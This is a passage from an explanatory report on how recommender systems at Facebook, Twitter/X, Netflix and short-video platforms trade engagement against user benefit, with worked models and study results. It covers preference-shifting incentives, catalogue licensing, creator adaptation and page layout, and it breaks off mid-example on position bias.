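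In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The new ranking moved posts up based partly on predicted comments and shares. The name suggests a benefit to users, and Facebook tested for one. In one test, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In other large samples, the effects on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed people who mattered to the user were insignificant or barely significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

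These results suggest that any average benefit to users was small. They don't prove there was none, because broad survey measures are noisy and most ranking changes are too small to move them. Counting comments has a weakness as a measure of benefit, since people comment to insult strangers as well as to congratulate friends. In 2021 Facebook removed the boost that political posts received for predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop said they used modified rankings for political and health content.

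Platform operators are right that ranking by engagement increases use. In 2020, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users mostly chronological feeds, and over three months the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But greater use doesn't necessarily mean that people benefit.

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

A platform that cared only about its users could still mistake engagement for benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make users better off but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest's bowl of crisps is empty and refills it, when the guest had hoped someone would take it away.

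In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and views items one after another. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Once it stops wanting more, further items are worth nothing to it. The user could instead spend the time each item takes on something else worth *W*.

The user can't always leave at the right moment, however. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive side, and the user then moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

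items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the overrun. Both parts make the session longer, but the overrun reduces the benefit.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The wanted part of the session then lasts 10 items on average and yields a net benefit of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

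| Moreishness *p* | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

At a moreishness of 0.85, a visit would leave the user worse off on average, so the user's considered side decides not to visit. The platform would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the benefit has fallen to zero.

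Suppose the platform improves its content instead, so that the wanted part of the session lasts 14 items and there is no overrun. The average session is again 14 items, but the benefit is 7 rather than 1. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed using the same data couldn't either.

Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. If *v* increases with *p*, say as 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when the average session is between 18 and 19 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to user benefit only until *p* reaches 0.5.

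The model also gives a reason to doubt Netflix's two measures, viewing time and retention. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8 in the table, viewing goes up by 40% and nobody leaves, so a change that removed four-fifths of the benefit would pass a test based on both measures. The model can't show how often this happens on real services. It also assumes that the considered side's view is the person's true interest, which not everyone will accept, since people sometimes talk themselves out of harmless fun.

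### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what the engagement-based ranking on Twitter, now X, selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

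Every participant rated tweets from both feeds, so this was an audit rather than a randomized experiment. Comparing the engagement-ranked tweets with recent tweets from followed accounts helps separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow. The table gives the average difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

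| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

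People slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, so engagement carries some information about what they want. For political tweets, the preference was reversed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, so measuring time spent would not have revealed this reversal.

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated preference. They took the twenty or so tweets that each person had rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier than the engagement feed, with less anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides. However, partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained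 about as common as in the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

Nobody used the re-ranked feed, and it drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil ones from the other political side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

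A later study of X looked at people's values instead of their opinions of individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked how much they cared about values such as tradition, caring for others and personal security. A language model then estimated which of these values each post in their feeds expressed. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

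Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore receive more posts of the same kind. This explanation is plausible but not yet established. Only 6.8% of recorded engagements were replies, the analysis covered 961 engagements by 149 people, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing the weight on replies.

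### Systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender system can also improve its results by changing what people like. Suppose a viewer with broad tastes clicks on half of a system's suggestions, one per visit. If the system spends ten visits pushing one narrow topic, the viewer clicks only 40% of the time during those visits but becomes keen on the topic and clicks 80% of the time afterwards. Training for total clicks over 100 visits favors this strategy, because it yields 76 clicks (4 and then 72) instead of 50. Training for only the next click does not, because of the initial drop. The change in taste can happen without any engineer intending it, since training reinforces whichever sequence of suggestions collected more clicks.

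Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this incentive can take effect even when engineers reward only immediate results. They used a simple game in which cooperating lowers the score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Software trained only on the current round's score learned not to cooperate, as intended. They then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have higher scores, so they survived and cooperation often spread.

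In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, this method of training improved the predictions of what users would click. It also made users' interests change more and sped up changes in which kinds of people used the service. Because the simulation assumed that showing someone a topic always increased their interest in it, it demonstrates the mechanism but can't estimate its size. In principle, a company that keeps whichever version did best over several months is doing a slower form of the same selection.

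In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied systems that engineers train openly for long-term engagement. In their simulation, such a system pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A system trained only for the next choice had a weaker version of the same effect, so short-term training is only a partial remedy. Compared with how preferences would have developed under random recommendations, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-term one. Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies predict preference shifts before releasing a system and penalize shifts that look suspicious. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happened in practice.

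Later experiments on working platforms have mostly measured political attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months did not significantly change how people felt about their political opponents. They also cite research finding that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through outside links and subscriptions, which suggests that many had gone looking for them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that showed people less from sources that shared their politics. Participants spent about as much time on Facebook as before, and they engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. If the feed had created their taste for such posts, one might have expected it to fade, although the remaining posts may have been the most appealing ones.

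These findings are evidence against large, rapid effects on the average user's politics. They are weaker evidence about effects on other interests, such as diet videos or gambling, or on small groups who may react much more strongly. The experiments also changed the feed for some individuals while everyone else kept posting as usual, so they could not measure any effect on what people choose to post. None compared a system trained to maximize the next click with one trained to maximize engagement over months, which would test the simulations.

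### Asking people instead

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, ask critics of engagement optimization what social media should optimize for instead. The usual answer is to ask users what they value, but few reply. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the video company Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which works out to less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms only a few percent of users use buttons such as "show less", so these buttons don't make up for the missing answers.

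Because few users answer surveys, companies train models to predict how the rest would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained around 4% of the variation and were an imprecise substitute for actual satisfaction when ranking items.

Survey answers have biases too. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, which excludes people who left before then. Answers also depend heavily on wording, so "Do you like this post?" can get quite different results from "Is this post good for the world?" Most people give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which is presumably why YouTube once offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

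A survey can itself introduce an unstated objective. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the question let the company cite users' apparent preferences to justify a demotion it already wanted. The demotion may well have been a good idea, but the survey answers would only partly explain it.

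Engagement data are also biased, because a small share of users accounts for most likes and comments. A platform can instead send a survey to a random sample of users. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), which describes a news service run for research, notes that surveys can also reveal what "passive" users think of their recommendations. The scarcity of survey answers is therefore a reason to combine them with engagement data rather than ignore them.

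Tests of adding predicted survey answers to ranking are fairly encouraging. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told a workshop that at least one of their survey models was linked to better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

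Li and colleagues at Kuaishou handled the questionnaire answers in a separate part of the model so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and viewing would not outweigh them. They then trained the main ranking to agree with the answers, adapting a method used to fit language models to human preferences. They report that satisfaction measures improved in live tests, and the company now uses the system. To check the questionnaire, they showed that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual with the video and dissatisfied viewers less. This suggests that viewers answered honestly, but the more closely their answers match their behaviour, the less information the answers add to the behavioural data.

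*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a correction for biased satisfaction labels on a short-video platform. In seven-day live tests, one of which used Li and colleagues' system as the starting point, the correction improved every measure of "user satisfaction" that the researchers tracked. Those measures were retention, time in the app, watch time, videos viewed, likes, follows, forwards and comments, and none of them came from asking users whether they were satisfied.

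## How the available content limits what can be recommended

A recommender system can rank only the items that its operator has and is allowed to show. On Netflix, these items differ between countries because studios often license a film for a single country or region, and often exclusively to one service. According to Netflix's *Why isn’t a TV show or movie available in your country?*, different companies may own the rights to a film in different places, a rival service may hold them, or the rights may not be for sale. Even some of Netflix's own productions are missing in certain countries because another company has the rights there.

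Licences also make it harder to predict what people want. If nobody in Thailand has watched a film, it may be unpopular there or unavailable, and software that mistakes unavailability for unpopularity will underestimate demand for it. For years Netflix grouped countries with similar catalogues and ran a separate copy of its algorithms for each group, which largely avoided the problem. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that by 2015 the company was building a single worldwide system that would take each country's catalogue into account.

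Existing licences limit which films the software can rank tonight, but over a few years the company partly chooses which licences it holds. When a licence expires, Netflix considers whether the rights are still available, how popular the title is in the region and how much the licence costs. A title's popularity depends partly on how often the system recommended it, so this year's recommendations can affect next year's catalogue.

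*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes a way to estimate what a title adds, apart from the effect of recommendations, by comparing predicted viewing with and without it. If 1,000 people watch a film one evening and 700 of them would otherwise have watched something else on Netflix, the film adds only 300 viewers. The paper extends the method to titles Netflix does not yet have, using descriptions and labels in place of viewing records. The estimates for actual titles are confidential.

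### Missing languages and failed searches

A licensed film is of no use to someone who can't understand its audio or subtitles. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give the example of a member who would love *House of Cards* but understands only Thai, when Netflix has no Thai audio or subtitles for it. They suggest that perhaps the system shouldn't recommend the series to that member. Netflix's *Can't find a TV show or movie* now lists profile language among the reasons a title may not appear, and links to instructions for seeing everything available in the country. Some users, however, complained in reviews analysed for *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) that Netflix displayed film titles in their language, and that they found out whether the film itself was available in that language only when they started watching.

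Members are more likely to notice a missing film when they search for it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show the results for the query "usual", presumably typed by someone looking for *The Usual Suspects*, which Netflix did not have at the time. Netflix recommended films such as *Reservoir Dogs*, *Pulp Fiction* and *Taxi Driver* instead.

Lamkhede and Das (2019), who both worked at Netflix, estimated in *Challenges in Search on Streaming Services* that at least 13% of searches there were for videos outside the catalogue. They also estimated that roughly 75% of all searches were for a particular title. If all the searches for unavailable videos were title searches, at least one title search in six failed.

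Good substitutes for an unavailable film are hard to find. A recommender system often treats two films as similar because the same people watched both, but it has no viewing records for a film that nobody on the service can watch. Lamkhede and Das found that relying on descriptions alone gave worse results. They also consider telling members that a title is unavailable, but write that it is unclear how this would affect members' view of the service. Netflix staff were therefore aware that disclosure might affect the company's image, though this doesn't show that the company withheld the information for that reason. The difficulty of explaining a failed search when the query is only three letters long may also have been a reason.

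Netflix's *Lock icon on a profile or title* explains that licences exclude some titles from the cheaper plan with advertisements, and that these titles appear with a lock when members search or browse. Members can get the full catalogue by changing to a plan without advertisements. Netflix may show the locked titles because members can pay more to watch them, whereas a notice about a film it doesn't have on any plan might send them to a rival, though this is an inference from the incentives. A simpler explanation is that Netflix knows exactly which titles it holds for its other plans, but would need a database of every film in the world to recognize all the ones it lacks.

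### Effective catalogue size

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that personalization helps members use more of the catalogue, and they measure this with the "effective catalog size". List the *n* titles from most to least watched, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of all viewing hours that goes to the title in position *i*. Then

effective catalogue size = 2(1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + *n* × *p*ₙ) − 1

The sum in brackets is the average position of an hour of viewing. The measure equals 1 if one title accounts for all the viewing and *n* if all *n* titles have equal shares. For three titles with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average position is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7, so the effective size is 2 × 1.7 − 1 = 2.4.

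A high value shows that viewing is spread across many titles. It doesn't show that each person watches a variety of titles, because the value is also 3 when three people each watch a different film over and over. It also doesn't show that the catalogue contains what people most want. Suppose a service has one hit with 70% of viewing and three other films with 10% each, for an effective size of 2.2. If the service loses the licence for the hit and viewing divides evenly among the other three, the effective size rises to 3, although everyone has less to choose from.

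Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that personalization made the effective catalogue roughly four times as large at a typical point in the ranking. The personalized figure counts positions in each member's own ranking, not titles, so the increase doesn't mean that members watched four times as many titles. If every member watched only their own top suggestion, the value would be 1, even if those suggestions were thousands of different films. They also concede that random recommendations might spread viewing more evenly, so spreading viewing is not enough to justify a system.

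Better evidence comes from each title's share of viewing. The Netflix viewing model uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares and rises as viewing becomes more concentrated. For the three titles above, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The model predicts that recommending the most popular titles to everyone would raise the index by 42.5%, while random recommendations would lower it by only 2.5% and reduce engagement by 16%. The current system therefore appears to spread viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would, while choosing titles that people are more likely to watch.

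An experiment by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, supports the same conclusion. It followed about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the existing recommender system, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. The improvements lowered the concentration index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. Viewing shifted from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. All the researchers were Netflix employees, but they had no obvious reason to hide a larger gain for obscure titles.

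### Do recommendations make a thin catalogue look fuller?

Critics have long suspected that Netflix's recommendations distract members from the gaps in its catalog. The Dish's *The Netflix Network, Ctd* (2014) quotes the Reuters writer Felix Salmon, who argued that Netflix couldn't afford what its subscribers most wanted to watch. Its DVD customers had kept a queue of films they wanted to see, but the streaming service dropped the queue and searched "its own limited library" for films they might like. Flavorwire's *The Problem With Netflix’s Goofy Sub-Genre Algorithms* calls the genre rows filler that pushes lesser titles so that viewers don't notice what is missing.

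The suspicion is most plausible when the costs and the design of the page are considered together. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2014), Salmon put the price of streaming rights to every major Hollywood blockbuster at hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than subscriptions of $7.99 a month could recover. Members who like the few titles they look at have little reason to wonder what else there might be, and those who search for a missing film see substitutes, so Netflix can keep them as subscribers without buying the rights to that film.

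Vicki Boykis, who writes the newsletter Normcore Tech, argued in 2019 that precise recommendations for unusual tastes mattered less to Netflix as it grew, because it needed shows that most people would watch and had reason to promote its own titles. She also thought rows of suggestions made it easier for Netflix to show people what it wanted them to see. Her argument is about which titles Netflix favours, and it doesn't establish that the rows make the catalogue look larger.

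Netflix's American catalogue did shrink for a time. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Netflix's American Catalog Has Shrunk Dramatically in Just Two Years*, reported an outside tracker's finding that it had lost 2,571 titles, or 31.7%, since January 2014, which implies a fall from about 8,100 titles to 5,500. TechRadar's *The Netflix library of shows and movies is shrinking* reported another count, of 5,302 titles in September 2016. By October 2025 there were about 7,000, a partial recovery if the counts are comparable. Shorenstein Center's *Doc Distro Lit Review* summarizes an article with the opposite complaint, that viewers get lost among more than 16,000 titles, though that figure probably covers many countries. Salmon's complaint was about which films were missing, and these counts don't show that.

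There is good evidence that recommendations help members get more out of a given catalogue. In the 2025 experiment, both groups had access to the same titles, but the group with the improved system watched 1.2% more different titles and finished or watched a substantial part of 1.3% more. The average title was about as well liked, or slightly less. The viewing model also suggests that recommendations do more than promote filler. In the model, people are more likely to watch a title the system recommends to them than an average member is to watch it without a recommendation. Only 6.8% of this difference comes from the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. The rest comes from choosing people who were already more likely to watch the title, or who respond more strongly to seeing it.

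Recommendations can't hide a catalog's gaps from everyone, as the failed searches show. Frey's *The Internet Suggests* also reports surveys from November 2018 in which British adults said what was most likely to guide their choices on video services. Word of mouth came first at 51%, compared with 13% for personalized on-screen recommendations. People who arrive with a friend's suggestion in mind will soon find out whether the service has it. These answers are hard to reconcile with Netflix's estimate that recommendations influence 80% of viewing hours. Both figures could be right if people don't notice the influence, or if they hear about a series from a friend and then start it from the home page.

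None of this evidence measures how full the catalogue seems to members. A direct test would ask people in both groups of an experiment like Aridor and colleagues' to estimate how many films from a given list Netflix has. Until then, it is reasonable to think that recommendations make gaps in the catalogue less noticeable, because they fill the screen with appealing alternatives. The evidence that Netflix designed them for this purpose is weak, because a company that only wanted to help people choose would also show appealing alternatives.

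### New items and reserved exposure

Users supply most of the content on a video-sharing site or social network, so there is no fixed catalogue to license. New items arrive constantly, so far more of the content has the same problem as a newly added film, which is hard to recommend because it lacks a viewing history. A film service can partly make up for this with detailed descriptions and labels written by staff, but many uploads have little more than a title.

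A platform can't reliably judge a new video from a few showings. Suppose 60% of suitable viewers would finish the video, and the platform drops any video that 40% or fewer finish. After 10 showings to suitable viewers, there is about a one-in-six chance that four or fewer have finished it and the platform drops a good video by bad luck. After 100 showings, the chance is well below one in a thousand. Once the platform has dropped the video, it collects no more data that could correct the mistake.

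A platform can reduce such mistakes by reserving some exposure for new items or new creators. Suppose it fills a million recommendation slots a day and reserves 2% of them. Those 20,000 slots are enough to test 200 videos 100 times each. If viewers finish 40% of the untested videos and 60% of the usual ones, the reserve lowers the overall completion rate from 60% to 59.6%. Viewers get slightly worse recommendations today, but they benefit later if the tests turn up videos they like.

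The reserve of showings has to grow with the number of uploads. If people upload 2,000 videos a day, the same 20,000 showings give each one only 10. Cheaper production, for example with AI tools, would make each test less reliable unless the platform enlarged the reserve or screened uploads first. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described a milder version of this problem at Netflix in 2015, where a strong feedback loop favoured titles that were already doing well. They listed better ways of adding randomness among the open problems.

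### Keeping suppliers active

Creators may also stop posting if too few people see their work. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, model a platform on which each supplier leaves unless it reaches a minimum audience. The platform aims to make users as well off as possible over the long run, but it must either give each supplier that audience or lose the supplier.

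Mladenov and colleagues' first example has six users and three suppliers, here called A, B and C, and each supplier needs two viewers per round. The table shows which supplier each user sees and how much the user benefits, using 0.1 for the one quantity they leave unspecified.

| User | Best match, first round | Best match, later rounds | Plan that keeps all suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 2.0 | A, 2.0 | A, 2.0 |
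| 2 | A, 2.0 | A, 2.0 | A, 2.0 |
| 3 | A, 1.1 | A, 1.1 | B, 0.9 |
| 4 | B, 2.0 | B, 2.0 | B, 2.0 |
| 5 | B, 1.1 | B, 1.1 | C, 0.9 |
| 6 | C, 2.0 | B, 0 | C, 2.0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

If everyone sees their best match, C has only one viewer and leaves. User 6 is then shown B, which has no value to them. The alternative plan sends user 5 to C, and user 3 to B to replace user 5. Those two users lose 0.2 each per round and user 6 gains 2.0, so the plan is ahead after two rounds.

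The platform could get the same result by adding a bonus to each supplier's ranking score, say 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C. User 3 moves to B only if B's bonus is above 0.2, and user 5 moves to C only if C's bonus is more than 0.2 above B's. C's bonus must therefore be above 0.4. This threshold equals the shadow price of an extra viewer for C, because two users have to move and each loses 0.2. To an outsider, C's bonus would look like favouritism or a paid promotion, even though the platform in this example cares only about its users. A platform that wanted to keep C for its own revenue could use the same bonus.

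The losses can be distributed unfairly. In another example, a supplier needs ten viewers and has nine. The platform can keep the supplier by moving one user away from a better match. With the same value of 0.1, that user loses 0.8 per round so that nine others can gain 0.1 each. The total rises by only 0.1, and many people would think it wrong to impose the loss, especially under a label such as "Recommended for you". Mladenov and colleagues show how to add a penalty for the largest loss any user suffers.

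In simulations where some topics were much more popular than others, an average of 42 suppliers survived under this method, compared with about 34 when everyone got the best match. Users were better off on average, although some of those best served by the old system lost out. The simulations assume that the platform knows everyone's tastes and how large an audience each supplier needs, but real platforms have to guess both. A supplier who knew about the rule could also threaten to leave to get a bonus.

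### How creators adapt to the ranking

The suppliers in this model either stay or leave, but real creators can also change what they make. Suppose a creator can produce a careful video, which 60% of viewers finish and 1% comment on, or a provocative one, which 40% finish and 5% comment on. If the ranking score is the chance of finishing plus *w* times the chance of a comment, the provocative video ranks higher whenever *w* is above 5. With a weight of 10, creators who want an audience will learn to make provocative videos. If the platform later cuts the weight to 2, careful videos will rank higher again, but there may be few to recommend until creators switch back.

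Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has paid too little attention to how feeds affect what people post. Experiments on whether ranked feeds change people's opinions have had mixed results. Earlier work on Facebook and Instagram did not find such a change, but a later experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions. Clementson argues that even when a feed persuades nobody directly, people may learn from it which messages spread and post accordingly, gradually changing what everyone can see. The paper is a commentary that proposes this mechanism and leaves open how large the effect is.

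Ordinary A/B tests can't measure how a new ranking changes the supply of content, because changing the feed for a few users gives creators no reason to adapt. The Facebook and Instagram experiments had the same limitation. The supply starts to change only after the platform gives everyone the new ranking, and by then there is no comparison group. A better test would apply the new ranking to a whole country or language community, where most of a creator's audience would be affected.

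Adaptation can also benefit users. For example, eBay's redesigned product pages rewarded sellers for cutting prices. The effect depends on what the ranking rewards and how easily creators can supply it without making anything of value.

Outside comparisons have a similar limitation. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, but both feeds drew on posts written on a platform where the engagement ranking already determined who got an audience. If the ranking had made posts angrier in general, the chronological feed would have been angrier too, and the comparison would have understated the ranking's full effect.

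## How screens, page layout and computing time limit what is shown

A typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, according to consumer research that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cited in 2015. By then the member has looked at 10 to 20 titles on one or two screens, perhaps three of them in detail. After that, the member is substantially more likely to give up and leave. The homepage at the time had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each, or up to 3,000 places, so the typical member looked at less than 1% of a full page before losing interest.

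Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe the recommender's task as making sure that each member finds something compelling within two screens and understands why it might interest them. Finding the best match in the catalogue is a different task, which would best serve a member with unlimited patience.

The two tasks can call for different titles. Suppose a member wants a comedy on 70% of evenings and a documentary on the other 30%, and the service can't tell which. The first screen holds ten titles. Each title of the right kind has a one-in-four chance of appealing that evening, independently of the others, and titles of the wrong kind have none. Any comedy then has a 17.5% chance of appealing and any documentary only 7.5%, so a system that ranked titles one by one would show ten comedies. The chance that the member finds something is

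ten comedies: 0.7 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) = 66%

six comedies, four documentaries: 0.7 × (1 − 0.75⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 78%

The mixed screen is better for the member even though it contains four weaker matches. But aiming for a quick success puts a film that takes a minute to explain at a disadvantage against a familiar one. It also means a member can settle for an acceptable comedy without learning that row 30 had a better one, and the viewing data would show a success either way.

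### Choosing rows is also recommending

Netflix arranges titles in themed rows so that members can skip a whole group that doesn't suit their mood. *Learning a Personalized Homepage* (Alvino and Basilico, 2015) describes how the software assembled a page. The software gathered groups of titles that might suit the member, removed unsuitable titles and some that the member had already watched, and ranked the rest within each group. It then selected rows, deleted repeats and trimmed the page to fit the device.

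Selecting rows matters as much as ranking the titles inside them. If a thriller comes first in a row placed 35th on the page, most members will never see it. The simplest method scores each row separately and takes the best, but can fill a page with late-night, family and romantic comedies. A better method picks rows one at a time, taking account of those already chosen. Scoring whole pages would be better still, but there are too many to score. Choosing and ordering just five rows from 10,000 candidates gives about 10²⁰ possible pages.

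To compare methods, Netflix measured the share of the titles relevant to a member that appeared in the first *m* rows and *n* columns. On a device that shows three rows of four titles, a page scores 0.4 if two of five relevant titles appear in those rows. The same page may score lower on a smaller screen.

Rows also differ in how strongly they keep a member from browsing further, which *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls "stopping power". A "Continue Watching" row near the top has a lot of stopping power because people tend to resume a series they have started. Putting that row first saves them time, but they scroll past fewer new titles than if it were lower. Rows with larger artwork also tend to reduce scrolling. An operator can therefore change what people watch by moving rows or resizing artwork, without changing any title's score.

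*GenPage* presents a Netflix system in which one model generates the whole homepage. Netflix can pin a row to a fixed position, such as popular games in second place, by blocking every other choice for that position. In an experimental version that Netflix has not yet tested on members, engineers also reward the model for keeping "business-critical rows or entities" from appearing too low. That phrase could cover anything from a live event to a new line of business.

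### Choosing the picture

Netflix also chooses which image or short preview represents each title. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to pick the image or preview most likely to get a particular member to respond, for instance by playing the title. A member who has often responded to pictures of one actor may see that actor featured prominently in the images for new titles.

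Netflix chooses personalized pictures once a day, but only for the 500 or so titles most likely to come up for each profile. For other titles it uses the picture that works best with members in general. This cuts the cost of the advance computation by up to 50%. Kong and colleagues say it makes no material difference to members, who mostly see their top titles anyway. Still, when a title outside the 500 does appear, it is at a disadvantage because its picture is less persuasive.

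Netflix's 2025 redesign of its television homepage gave some indication of how much artwork affects viewing. The main artwork format changed almost overnight to one for which Netflix had little data. Engineers had prepared a new model that combined data from all five formats and analysed what the images showed. In a month-long test during the launch, members with the new model streamed 0.184% more hours than those with the old one. Kong and colleagues extrapolate this to about 350 million hours a year. Netflix has over 300 million subscribers, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), so the gain is roughly one hour per subscription per year.

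A picture can show members what a film offers, but it can also exaggerate the role of an actor with a small part. Netflix weights each type of response by its estimated value for long-term satisfaction, which should discourage misleading pictures. The published results measure viewing and discovery, but not whether members thought the pictures represented the films fairly.

### Grids and single-video feeds

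On a grid, a member can compare a dozen titles before choosing one. But the resulting record provides little information, since it might contain only one play and a page of titles that the member either rejected or never noticed.

A feed like TikTok's fills the screen with one video at a time, so the user considers each one at least briefly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user gets about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours in the app, or about 16 seconds per video. The user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and swipes the other 280 or so away sooner. The platform therefore collects about 400 responses a day from such a user, including quick rejections that a grid can't record.

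When a feed shows one video at a time, users can judge that video only against earlier ones and a guess about what comes next. The platform sets the order, and the video starts playing before the user has chosen anything.

Watch time from a feed is also hard to interpret because it depends on the length of the video. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) notes that a common rule, which counts a video as relevant if someone watches more than half of it, favours short videos. Under this rule, a 15-second joke watched for 10 seconds counts as relevant, but a one-minute explanation watched for 25 seconds does not. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) proposes comparing each response with the response expected given the video's length, the session and the user's habits.

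Errors in interpreting watch time can matter because watch time strongly affects what feeds recommend. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared automated sessions on topics such as the war in Ukraine. Some sessions skipped every video after three seconds, while others watched relevant videos for longer. Differences of 3 to 60 seconds in watch time led to large and lasting changes in what YouTube recommended, although trending videos or the time of day could have affected some results.

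Some services now use both designs. In April 2026, Netflix announced Clips, a personalized vertical feed where members can swipe through clips and go from one to the full title (Roseveare, 2026, *Netflix refreshes mobile experience for APAC users*).

### How position misleads the next round of training

A position effect is a difference in how often people choose an item that comes from where it appears, rather than from what it is. The standard model multiplies two probabilities:

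P(click) = P(user looks at the item) × P(click, given that the user looks)

The first depends on position. In the simplest version, the second depends only on the item and serves as a measure of its relevance.

Suppose a service shows two films on 10,000 screens, always with film A at the top and film B lower down.

| | Film A (top) | Film B (lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Users who look at it | 90% | 30% |
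| Of those, users who click | 10% | 15% |
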